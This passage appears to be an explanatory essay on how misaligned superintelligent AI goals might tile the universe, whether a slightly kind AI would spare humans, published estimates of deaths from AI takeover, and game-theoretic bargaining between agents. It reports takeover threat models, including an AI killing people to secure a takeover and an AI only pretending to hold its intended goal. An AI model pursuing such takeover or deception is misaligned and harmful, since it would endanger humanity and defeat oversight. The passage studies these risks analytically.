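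One reader objected that very few philosophers want to maximize hedonium, and another that even people who say they do may go on raising families and listening to complicated music. Ngo accepted that most self-described hedonic utilitarians aren't fully committed, but still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. The comparison shows that a mind that starts with ordinary, varied values can come to want a tiled universe through reasoning. But most people who consider the same arguments reject the conclusion, so the comparison gives little reason to think that reflection usually leads there.

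### Concepts that describe large things

Another objection, which a reader raised with Ngo, is based on how neural networks represent images. In convolutional networks, long the standard type for recognising images, early layers examine small patches separately and detect edges and curves. Later layers combine these into features that cover much of the picture, such as the presence of a dog. The reader argued that if an AI's goals are built from its most advanced concepts, they should concern large structures rather than molecular ones.

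Ngo replied that the concept of a dog includes everything the network needs to use it, such as fur, mouths, noses and barking. If only the final "dog" neuron counted, every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple, no matter how much else the network needed to use it. On this view, "dog" is a complicated concept, and a mind under pressure to simplify would move away from it.

The reader answered that Ngo was using two meanings of simplicity. A network compresses a picture well if a few active features are enough to describe it. But a network that can do this for any picture may need a vast number of internal connections, so good compression can require a more complicated network. Even if intelligence requires the first kind of simplicity, it doesn't follow that an intelligent agent's goals will have the second. Another reader added that simplifying a concept until it works less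 well isn't intelligent, and that a superintelligence would have plenty of room to store the detailed version.

These replies weaken Ngo's case for molecular goals more than they weaken the case for repetition. An agent that wants as many dogs as possible will keep making whatever fits its concept of a dog and takes the fewest resources to make. The repeated unit might be as large as a dog, or much smaller if a picture of a dog is enough.

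A newer form of the objection concerns language models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that developers first train these models on an enormous amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them fairly human-like concepts of honesty, helpfulness and so on. Honesty needs at least a speaker, a listener and something to be honest about, so no molecule could be an example of it. But an agent that wanted only as many honest statements as possible could run trillions of pairs of tiny programs, in which one program endlessly tells the other that two and two make four. To rule this out, the agent's goal would have to include not only the concept of honesty but also more of what people care about when they value it.

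### Goals that need each other

An agent may also have goals that are worth little separately. Suppose it wants complete sets of one clip, one staple and one clock, so that its score is the smallest of the three totals:

U = min(clips, staples, clocks)

The three items in a set take 1, 2 and 5 units of matter, as before, so a set takes 8 units and a million units make 125,000 sets. An extra clip adds nothing without a staple and a clock to go with it. Economists use the same formula for left and right shoes.

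Multiplying the totals has a milder effect:

U = clips × staples × clocks

The agent now uses a third of its matter for each goal and makes about 333,000 clips, 167,000 staples and 67,000 clocks. If it made only clips, it would score zero. Maximizing this product gives the same result as maximizing the sum of three equally weighted logarithmic scores, so it rules out dropping any goal but adds no new patterns. The agent can keep the clips in one galaxy and the clocks in another, since only the totals affect its score.

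If the things must be together, the repeated unit becomes larger. An agent might count towns, and count a place as a town only if it has a bakery, a school, a river and a hundred other features. It would then find the design that meets all these requirements with the fewest resources, and build it over and over. The towns would be identical, though each would contain plenty of variety. The longer the list of requirements, the more a single unit could contain, perhaps including people with rich lives. This could greatly affect the value of the outcome, even though there would still be only one pattern.

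Multiplying features *within* each town would lead the agent to build one gigantic town. If a town's score is its number of bakers times its number of teachers, doubling both quadruples the score, as in the s² row of the table above. Whether the town would be varied depends on whether the score favours different kinds of bakers.

### A taste for variety

Economists have a standard formula for a shopper who likes variety for its own sake, which Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz made popular in 1977:

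V = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each x is the amount of one variety, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The higher σ is, the more interchangeable the varieties are to the shopper.

If an agent has 100 units of matter, each clock takes 1 unit and ρ is 0.5, then 100 clocks of one design score 100. Four designs with 25 clocks each score (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400, and 100 clocks of different designs score 10,000. If ρ is 0.9, these three options score 100, 117 and 167. In general, spreading M units of matter evenly over n designs scores M × n^(1/(σ−1)), which always rises with n. If new designs take no resources to create, the agent uses every design available.

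Developing a new design would normally use some matter. Suppose the agent has a million units and needs 1,000 to develop each design. The best number of designs is then the total matter divided by 1,000σ. If σ is 2, the agent makes 500 designs with 1,000 copies of each. If σ is 10, it makes 100 designs with 9,000 copies of each. With ten times as much matter, it makes ten times as many designs and the same number of copies of each. An agent with this taste would invent more kinds of clock in a larger universe, so the claim that a strong optimizer leaves only a few kinds of thing would be false.

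That result depends on σ staying the same as designs multiply. The economics paper *Love-for-Variety* studies ways to model the intuition that gains from variety diminish, because varieties may become easier to substitute for each other as more become available. The ten-thousandth design for a clock is probably more like some existing design than the tenth was. If σ rises in this way, the agent has less reason to create new designs and puts more of its matter into copies.

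The formula also doesn't define what counts as a variety. It treats any two entries in the catalogue as equally different, so if the catalogue lists each shade of blue separately, the agent can make 500 varieties of clock that differ only in their paint.

### Boredom

People mind repeating what they have already done, which is a stronger demand than a taste for variety. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do most to ruin the future. His *Value is Fragile*, published eleven days later, gives an early version of the case of the repeated "best" day. In it, a mind with almost every human value except boredom finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out as it can reach. Such a mind is a squiggle maximizer whose repeated pattern is good by most human standards.

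Some readers replied that any intelligent agent would need boredom, because without it the agent would get stuck with a poor method. Yudkowsky answered that an agent can explore without enjoying novelty. It can search for better methods as long as searching is worthwhile, then use the best one it has found.

An agent may need to search only a little before it settles on a design to copy. In an invented example, an agent has a million units of matter, and its first design for a clip uses 2 units, 1 more than the minimum. Each 1,000 units used for research halves the excess. Without research the agent can make 500,000 clips, and after nine rounds it can make about 989,000. A tenth round would leave it with slightly fewer, so it uses 0.9 per cent of its matter for research and the rest for copies of the ninth design. If new obstacles kept appearing, it would have to explore for longer, but it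 would still stop once further research would use more matter than it saved.

If the agent values novelty in itself, the outcome depends on what it accepts as new. Yudkowsky points out that slightly changing the pixel colours in a level of *Super Mario Brothers* doesn't make it a new game, because by human standards the player is still doing the same thing. But he imagines aliens with a narrower idea of sameness, who are satisfied by a different shade each time. Their civilization would seem very repetitive to people, though not to the aliens.

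An agent that gives no points for exact duplicates could use the same loophole. It could make every clip unique by stamping each one with a 170-digit binary serial number. That allows about 10⁵¹ different numbers, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. To prevent this, the agent's goal has to specify which differences matter.

Yudkowsky suggests that an activity is new if it teaches an insight that the learner didn't already have. He thinks people shouldn't tire of breathing, which they can't avoid repeating, or of thinking, which covers an immense range of activities, but should seek novelty at the levels in between. He gives the example of a conscious chess program that has no access to its own workings. Every game seems different to it until it learns to watch its own code and finds that it has been running the same few routines. A rule against repeating those routines would forbid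 chess altogether, while a rule against repeating only exact positions would permit games that differ by one pointless move.

Even a good definition of novelty leaves open whether experiences must be new within one life or across all lives. If the agent adds up the value of separate lives and requires only that nobody be bored within a life, it can design one life full of discoveries and run it a trillion times. None of the people living it would repeat anything, but the agent would be repeating a whole life instead of a moment. Similarly, a rule that required novelty only within each civilization would allow copies of one civilization. Only a rule that compares each life with all the others prevents such copying.

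People disagree about whether each additional copy of something good should count as much as the first. Most would pay far less than a hundred times the ticket price to watch a film a hundred times, but many think that saving a hundred strangers is a hundred times as good as saving one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises this problem for exact duplicates. A utilitarian who values each individual separately and adds up the results seems bound to give each extra copy of a happy person full value, and so to regard a trillion runs of one excellent life as an extremely good outcome. Many people feel, however, that an extra copy adds less than a new person would.

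People also disagree about repetition within a life. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* pointed to players who enjoy thousands of rounds of *Mario Kart*, and asked whether it would be fair for people who need ever more complex games to use far more energy on their fun. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeated the best experience over and over. If they still thought so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them as something like paperclip maximizers. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's point that removing boredom entirely is a very specific way for values to be slightly wrong. A mind that was a little more tolerant of repetition than most people might still create a varied future. The missing-boredom case shows that one omission could be enough to produce tiling, but not how likely that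 omission is.

### Relationships and history

*Value is Fragile* contains another case, about goals that concern how a mind relates to the rest of the world. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether anything outside corresponds to them. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, when none of this has happened. The pattern that would satisfy this mind with the fewest resources contains only the feeling.

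If the feeling has to be true, the repeated pattern must be larger, because love takes two people and help takes a friend who was really in difficulty. The agent could still copy the whole arrangement, creating a trillion couples who meet in the same way or a trillion friends with identical problems and identical helpers. Discovery is harder to copy if it means being the first anywhere to learn something, but if it means learning something new to oneself, a trillion isolated students can each discover the same theorem.

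Yudkowsky also describes the reverse case, a machine that makes one real discovery after another but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. He isn't sure that such a machine is possible. If it is, its universe might be full of new things but worthless by his standards.

Goals about particular objects and their histories are harder to meet with copies. Someone who wants to preserve the oak her grandmother planted won't accept even an exact replica, because her grandmother didn't plant it. An agent with a million such goals would have a million different things to look after, but it could probably satisfy them all with a small part of its resources, because each goal concerns only one thing. If it also had an open-ended goal that copies could satisfy, it would use most of the rest for that goal. Goals about history alone would fill a universe with variety only if at least one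 were open-ended, such as the goal that every galaxy have a past unlike any other's. That goal would raise the same question about which differences matter.

Such goals are common among people but rare in discussions of superintelligence, where the AI usually wants the universe to contain as much as possible of some substance. Carlsmith complains about this in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title uses a nickname for the paperclip maximizer. He observes that the worry about misaligned AI also covers goals such as curing cancer, or some jumble left by training, yet the AIs in Yudkowsky's discussions often look like utilitarians who want to tile the universe. Even Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity can sound like a contest over which pattern fills the galaxies, with fun in place of paperclips.

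Carlsmith connects this habit with axiologies, which are ways of judging how good a whole world is. Someone who judges this way has a view about what belongs in every part of the world, including other people's gardens. A utility function could instead give weight to consent, property and other boundaries, and no weight to what people do within their own boundaries.

Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips but are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. They fill their own houses and warehouses with paperclips and leave their neighbours alone. Through honest work they gradually become the most powerful group in the world, and they eventually turn most of the future's resources into paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure territory, very large by present standards, in which to pursue whatever they like. Most matter would be in one pattern, but the universe would also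 contain all the variety that everyone else created. Carlsmith still thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of disaster from one in which the paperclip makers kill everyone and take what they had.

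## Whether some human-like goals in the bundle would leave room for people

An AI with billions of goals might have one that favours people, and people wouldn't need much. A spacefaring AI could reach at least a billion galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars, so a billionth of that would be at least one galaxy. The AI could turn everything else into squiggles and still leave humanity more room than it has ever had, so the universe would contain something worth having despite its lack of variety.

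Some enthusiasts for fast AI development draw a similar conclusion from size alone, arguing that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for the Earth. Yudkowsky answers with a comparison in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it in a Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who could use it. He could spend it on a very expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky thinks that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. Spending at random wouldn't make any particular purchase likely either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases at $77 each,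 and there are far more possible purchases than that.

Readers pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader objected that people would be asking only to keep what they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Both objections assume that the donor cares about the needy or about what belongs to others. Yudkowsky's comparison defeats the argument from size but leaves open whether an AI would care about either.

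### One goal among a billion

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want", even though the phrase must occur fairly often in AI training text. People do adopt odd little aims from things they hear. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one reader to carry forty-one stones indoors just to prove a point. But they suspect that this readiness to adopt aims is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. The book's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes an AI with 200 wants, none of them humanlike. For example, it wants an alien kind of symmetry, and it wants code that uses memory elegantly because that instinct was once useful for some other goal.

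The rarer the goals that would leave room for people, the less it helps for an AI to have many goals. If each goal had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving room for people, an AI with 1,000 goals would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one that did. If the chance for each goal were one in a trillion, even an AI with a million goals would have only a one in a million chance. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning to argue that a messy bundle of goals probably contains an insatiable one. They can't consistently reject it when it favours people, so they have to argue that the chance for each goal is tiny.

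Even if an AI had a humanlike drive, that might not help people. An AI with something like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient way to decide what to investigate, since exploring doesn't require enjoying it. If it kept the drive, living people would probably not be the best way to satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could use the same matter and energy to build minds it found far more interesting than human ones. An AI that valued its own history could preserve human brains in something like amber, or keep a record of how people's atoms were arranged, instead of keeping people alive.

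Even if the AI wants to preserve people, its other goals may change what it preserves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people who love nature would probably edit out the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the power. An AI might similarly want to edit the humans it kept. This can happen even when goals simply add up, because a modified human who also served another goal would have the same advantage as the clip-and-staple hybrids in the earlier example.

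Finally, "free people getting what they want" has many possible meanings. The AI might grant any wish within a small energy budget, in which case humanity would end the first time someone wished for that. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might digitize everyone's brain and leave the copies alone in a simulation, where the first to master the environment would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. An AI that learned the phrase from human writing would also have learned what people usually mean by it, so a long list of bad readings doesn't show that they are likely. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would make the AI want what people usually mean, even if it knew.

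### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of them. The first might turn to human values once its other goals were nearly satisfied, but the second would never pursue the values it lacked. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about the second case.

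In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's goal covers only some of these attributes, and the robot always prefers more of those. Each attribute has a minimum, and all draw on shared resources, so lowering any one makes room to raise another. They prove that if the robot's changes to the world settle down to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and raising one its goal covers, so the state would not be final.

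The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends online content, using four attributes whose squares can't add up to more than 100. For a simpler example with the same limit, suppose people value three things, health, friendship and freedom, and their total is the sum of the three scores, none of which can fall below zero. The AI's goal counts only health and friendship. The world starts with 3 for health, 3 for friendship and 9.06 for freedom, a total of 15.06. As the AI raises health and friendship, people at first benefit, and their total peaks at 17.32, when all three scores are 5.77. By the time health and friendship reach 7, freedom has fallen to 1.41. The AI then gives up all the remaining freedom to raise the other two to 7.07 each, gaining 0.14 points by its own measure while people lose ten times as much in freedom. People finish with a total of 14.14, less than they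 had at the start.

In this example, people lose only about a point, because freedom can't go below zero and the other scores make up for most of its fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss also depends on how people's values combine. If people multiplied the three scores instead of adding them, because health and friendship were worth nothing without freedom, their total would start at about 82, peak at 192 and end at 0.

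The proof assumes that attributes compete. If free people were also healthier, an AI that wanted health might protect freedom even if freedom weren't one of its goals. The proof also assumes that nobody changes the AI's goal. The authors show that people can do better if they update the goal at regular intervals, provided the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. According to NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020), the reviewers were mostly favourable, but one concern was how far the results apply to real systems.

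### Whether a small error is fatal

The theorem covers goals that omit something completely, whereas training might produce goals that include everything in slightly wrong proportions. Grace thinks this difference weakens the usual argument that human values are fragile. The case of the mind without boredom shows what happens when a mind completely lacks one component of human values, but it is weak evidence about smaller errors. She compares the missing component to a missing nose, which makes a face look badly wrong. Image generators almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might, just as someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom.

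The three-attribute example supports her. The table shows where the AI ends up if its goal gives full weight to health and friendship and varying weight to freedom.

| Weight on freedom | Health | Friendship | Freedom | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 0.71 | 14.81 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 16.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.97 | 5.97 | 5.37 | 17.30 |
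| 1 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 17.32 |

A weight that is 10 per cent too low lowers people's total by about a thousandth. Even if people multiply the scores instead of adding them, they get 191 out of a possible 192. The loss is this small because of the shape of the limit, under which each further point of health takes up more room than the last. If the three attributes drew on a common stock at a constant rate, and the AI's scores were linear, a weight of 0.9 on freedom would leave it with nothing. This is the corner solution again, where a small error in a weight can be as bad as omitting the attribute.

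Grace also argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that region, the future it made would be no worse, on average, than one chosen by some other human. She accepts that her argument fails if training produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything.

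The comparison with faces has another weakness. An image generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer would search for whatever scored highest on its measure of a face. That search could lead to strange images where the measure is least accurate, even if it scored ordinary faces accurately.

### Slight kindness towards those who already exist

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for the hope in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He defined kindness narrowly, as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and helping them get what they want. Humans show a little of this kindness. They care about how cows look, and well-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy that preference better than cows do, but they also care slightly about what actual cows want. People kill cows to serve other goals, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano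 thought humanity would use well over a millionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of weak agents, though cows would get only a small part of that.

An AI that was only slightly kind might still spare people, because it would gain so little by killing them. Commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano guessed that killing them would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth livable would mainly delay the AI's early growth, probably by about a month. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to mean that an AI would very probably not devote even a trillionth of its resources to kindness. Their confidence seemed odd to him, because humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

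Yudkowsky has listed many accidents of human history that may have made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke. AIs have comparable influences, since they learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating people well. He was more persuaded by the counterargument that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. But he thought continued training would remove kindness only if kindness put an AI at a disadvantage during training.

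Soares agreed that a trillionth of the AI's resources could give people now alive an enjoyable future, if the AI cared about their preferences in exactly the right way. But he doubted that even humans care about others in this way. He thought that if they met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply fulfil its desires. For example, someone might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish towards friendship. Soares worried that an AI's help would likewise come with alien improvements.

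Christiano thought this made ordinary helpfulness sound much harder than it is. People who see that their help is unwelcome usually try something else, without needing a complete theory of what the other party would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species could leave it alone. During the exchange, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that an AI with random drives would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

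Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI reflected on it. Someone from an earlier age might find it strange that people today do nothing for the gods, but people who stopped believing in those gods don't feel that they have abandoned a value. An AI might similarly decide that "existing agents" was a confused category and extend its kindness to better minds that it could create. Another participant replied that a mind with some kindness would foresee this danger and steer its reflection away from results it now found horrifying. That works only if the AI can foresee those results, and Habryka's point was that each step would seem reasonable to the mind taking it.

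An AI that cares slightly about people also won't necessarily spend a small fraction of its resources on them. As one critic pointed out, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. If the AI's other scores are logarithmic, giving up a billionth of its resources lowers its total score by about a billionth of a point for each unit of weight on those scores, however large the universe is. If they are linear, it loses a galaxy's worth of clips, and its concern for people has to outweigh all of them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a little for people in the decisions the AI actually faces. That makes the argument valid, but the definition assumes the favourable case.

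### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Scanning people's brains and running the copies might take about a trillionth. He gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because others, such as aliens it met later, would give it something in return. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that the AI itself would be kind enough to do so at roughly half.

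A small motive to spare people might still not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or it might be competing with other AIs that would overtake it. It might also never get around to something so unimportant to it, as often happens in human organizations. And a small motive wouldn't stop an AI from killing people to make its takeover more likely to succeed. Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would carry about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and kill about half of all people on average. He described his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

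One reader of the notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points from a star that humans use and gains 1,000 from a star that it uses itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up about eight million stars to keep them alive. But it would never give people a star they didn't need, because it would get a hundred times as many points from using the star itself. Small concerns normally lose out when scores are linear, as these are, but people survive here because the penalty for killing them is large compared with the value of one solar system, though tiny compared with everything the AI could have. The reader thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that training would produce such a preference, since developers who could get that much right would probably have prevented the takeover.

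In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they probably wouldn't die merely as a by-product of industrial growth unless the AI had disarmed them almost instantly. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average.

People might survive without having any say in the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that if AIs endorsed human welfare even slightly, people would probably survive and live as well as fairly modest resources allow, but would have only a tiny part of the cosmos. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call it a cosmic tragedy for humanity to be shut in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars.

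### A kind of thing, or someone in particular

Much of this disagreement depends on what the AI's goal is about. A goal about a kind of thing, such as happy humans, can be met by anything that counts as one. Suppose a living person needs 100 watts and the AI can run a simulated mind that meets its definition on 1 watt. The energy that supports one living person could then support a hundred simulated ones. An AI that wanted as many happy humans as possible would have a reason to replace everyone alive, and the more it cared about that goal, the more resources it would be willing to use to replace them. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's sunlight comparison, one reader suggested that such an AI might go further and tile the universe with chips that imitated only part of a human brain.

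A goal about particular people can't be met by replacing them. If the AI wants the eight billion people now alive to survive and get what they want, creating a trillion happier strangers doesn't achieve that. Christiano defines kindness in terms of particular individuals, which is why he contrasted what actual cows want with the appeal of cow-shaped objects. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about curiosity concerns an AI that wants something interesting and has no reason to prefer the people who already exist. Their argument is strong for goals like that, but it doesn't apply to kindness as Christiano defines it.

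Their other arguments apply to goals about individuals. An AI could care about particular people and still edit them, or misunderstand what they want. It would also need a reason to choose these individuals over others. One reader imagined people begging a distant successor of today's models to spare the Earth. The successor replies that countless generations of machines also helped to create it, and asks why humans have a better claim than those machines. An AI might still be able to meet a fixed number of small claims, since a thousand claims of a billionth each add up to only a millionth. But, as Greenblatt accepts, an AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would give no special weight to whoever was using the matter first.

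People disagree about which sort of goal would be enough for a good future. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), agrees that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but doesn't share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that it would. One of his reasons is that the AI might be a worthy descendant that carries on much of what is worth preserving in humanity. If nobody now alive survived, that outcome could still be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about those qualities, but not to someone who cares about the people themselves. Schwitzgebel's other reason is that people might design superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral, and such an AI might leave existing people alone without having a theory of what makes them valuable.

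## What different bargaining rules do to the outcome

When a single agent maximizes a weighted sum of its goals, it may give no resources to a goal that has a small weight or whose product takes a lot of resources to make. If the same goal belonged to a separate party, such as part of a mind or a whole AI, that party could refuse to cooperate until it got a share. The size of the share would depend on the bargaining rule the parties used.

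Economists call this a bargaining problem. *The Bargaining Problem* (John Nash, 1950) gave it its standard form, which consists of the outcomes the parties could bring about together (including lotteries), each party's score for every outcome, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no bargain. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can force disagreement alone. The outcomes worth considering are the Pareto-optimal ones, where no party can do better without another doing worse. Together they form the frontier.

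A party's scores have no natural unit. If a clip-maker gives every clip ten points instead of one, it makes the same choices. Much of the difference between bargaining rules comes from this.

### Why a merged agent might maximize a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), proved the theorem that people usually cite when they argue that a merged agent would maximize a weighted sum. It assumes that each party maximizes expected utility and that the merged agent does too. It also assumes Pareto indifference: if every party is indifferent between two options, so is the merged agent. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the merged agent's utility must then have the form

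U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where each u is one party's utility, each a is a fixed weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Pareto indifference means the merged agent's score can depend only on the parties' scores. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each party and the merged agent must value the toss at the average of their own scores for the two outcomes. At other odds, the average is weighted by the probabilities. The only functions of the parties' scores that always preserve these averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

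The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Pareto indifference alone allows even negative ones. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies compromise between agents that cannot communicate, uses a stronger condition that rules out negative weights. If every party rates one option at least as highly as another, the merged agent must too.

Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two agents that build a third to act for both. If Harsanyi's theorem applied, they would only have to bargain over the weights. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people.

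Efficiency is another reason to expect a weighted sum. Treutlein points out that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum, and that parties who act separately with different weights usually waste something. Suppose there are two regions, each with a million units of matter. A clip takes 1 unit in the first region and 2 in the second, while a staple takes 2 in the first and 1 in the second. If one party makes clips with half the matter in each region and the other makes staples with the rest, they get 750,000 of each. An agent that gives clips and staples equal weight in both regions makes only clips in the first and only staples in the second, and gets a million of each.

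The theorem also holds only if the parties agree about probabilities. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a certain star has planets, and B thinks the chance is 10 per cent. They are dividing enough matter for a million clips or half a million staples, so an even split gives A 500,000 clips and B 250,000 staples. If they agree instead that A takes everything if the planets exist and B takes everything if they don't, A expects 900,000 clips and B expects 450,000 staples, so both prefer the bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that when beliefs differ in this way, an efficient agent gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the agent observed.

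### One million units, two parties

Suppose A and B do agree about probabilities. A wants only clips, which take 1 unit of matter each, and B wants only staples, which take 2. A scores one point per clip, and B scores one point per staple. They have 1,000,000 units to share, and each gets nothing if they fail to reach a deal.

Under the plain sum, a unit of matter earns one point as a clip and half a point as part of a staple, so A gets everything. B gets nothing, the same as if it had refused, so it has no reason to agree. If B could have made even one staple alone, the deal would leave it worse off. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that economists don't usually count the sum as a bargaining solution because it can leave a party worse off than refusing would.

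Nash's rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If A gets m units, the product is m × (1,000,000 − m)/2, which is largest when m is 500,000. The parties make 500,000 clips and 250,000 staples.

The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain. One clip and one staple together take 3 units of matter, so the parties make about 333,333 of each. B uses two-thirds of the matter because its product takes twice as much to make as A's.

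The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain in a deal the other would still accept. Here those maximums are 1,000,000 clips and 500,000 staples, and each party gets half of its maximum, as under Nash's rule.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree in this example because both meet three conditions that are enough to determine the outcome: nothing is wasted, parties in identical positions get equal treatment, and the units of a party's score make no difference. If B counts half-staples instead of staples, every unit of matter is worth one point to whoever gets it. The parties are then in identical positions, so they must get equal amounts of matter. Nash derived his rule from these three conditions and a fourth, that removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't change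 the result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't meet the fourth.

The table shows how the results change with the situation. Each cell gives clips and then staples, in thousands.

| Rule | Original case | A wants at most 500,000 clips | B gives each staple 3 points | A alone could make 400,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 / 0 | 500 / 250 | 0 / 500 | 1,000 / 0 |
| Egalitarian | 333 / 333 | 333 / 333 | 600 / 200 | 600 / 200 |
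| Nash | 500 / 250 | 500 / 250 | 500 / 250 | 700 / 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 500 / 250 | 333 / 333 | 500 / 250 | 700 / 150 |

When A wants at most 500,000 clips, the original Nash outcome is still available, and Nash's rule still selects it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A less, because A's best possible outcome has halved. According to *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), economists dispute whether such lost options are irrelevant, and that dispute motivated the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

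When B gives each staple three points, B's preferences and the physical facts stay the same, but the plain sum now gives B everything and the egalitarian rule gives B less than before. A party could gain from the plain sum just by reporting larger numbers. Kıbrıs describes a similar case in which the European Union and a country that wants to join bargain over a tariff. Under Nash's rule, doubling all the EU's scores doesn't change the tariff.

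In the last column, A has less to lose from disagreement, so it can demand more, but the plain sum doesn't account for this. Where such an advantage might come from, and whether it should count as power, matters more for deals between separate AIs.

Nash also gave an example with ordinary goods. Bill and Jack have no money but can swap items such as a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a pen. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack the ball, although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. Giving it to Jack makes their gains 12 and 5, with a product of 60. Bill's gain falls by a seventh, while Jack's rises by a quarter. Because the product depends on these proportional changes, maximizing it almost never leaves anyone with nothing.

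### When every split ties

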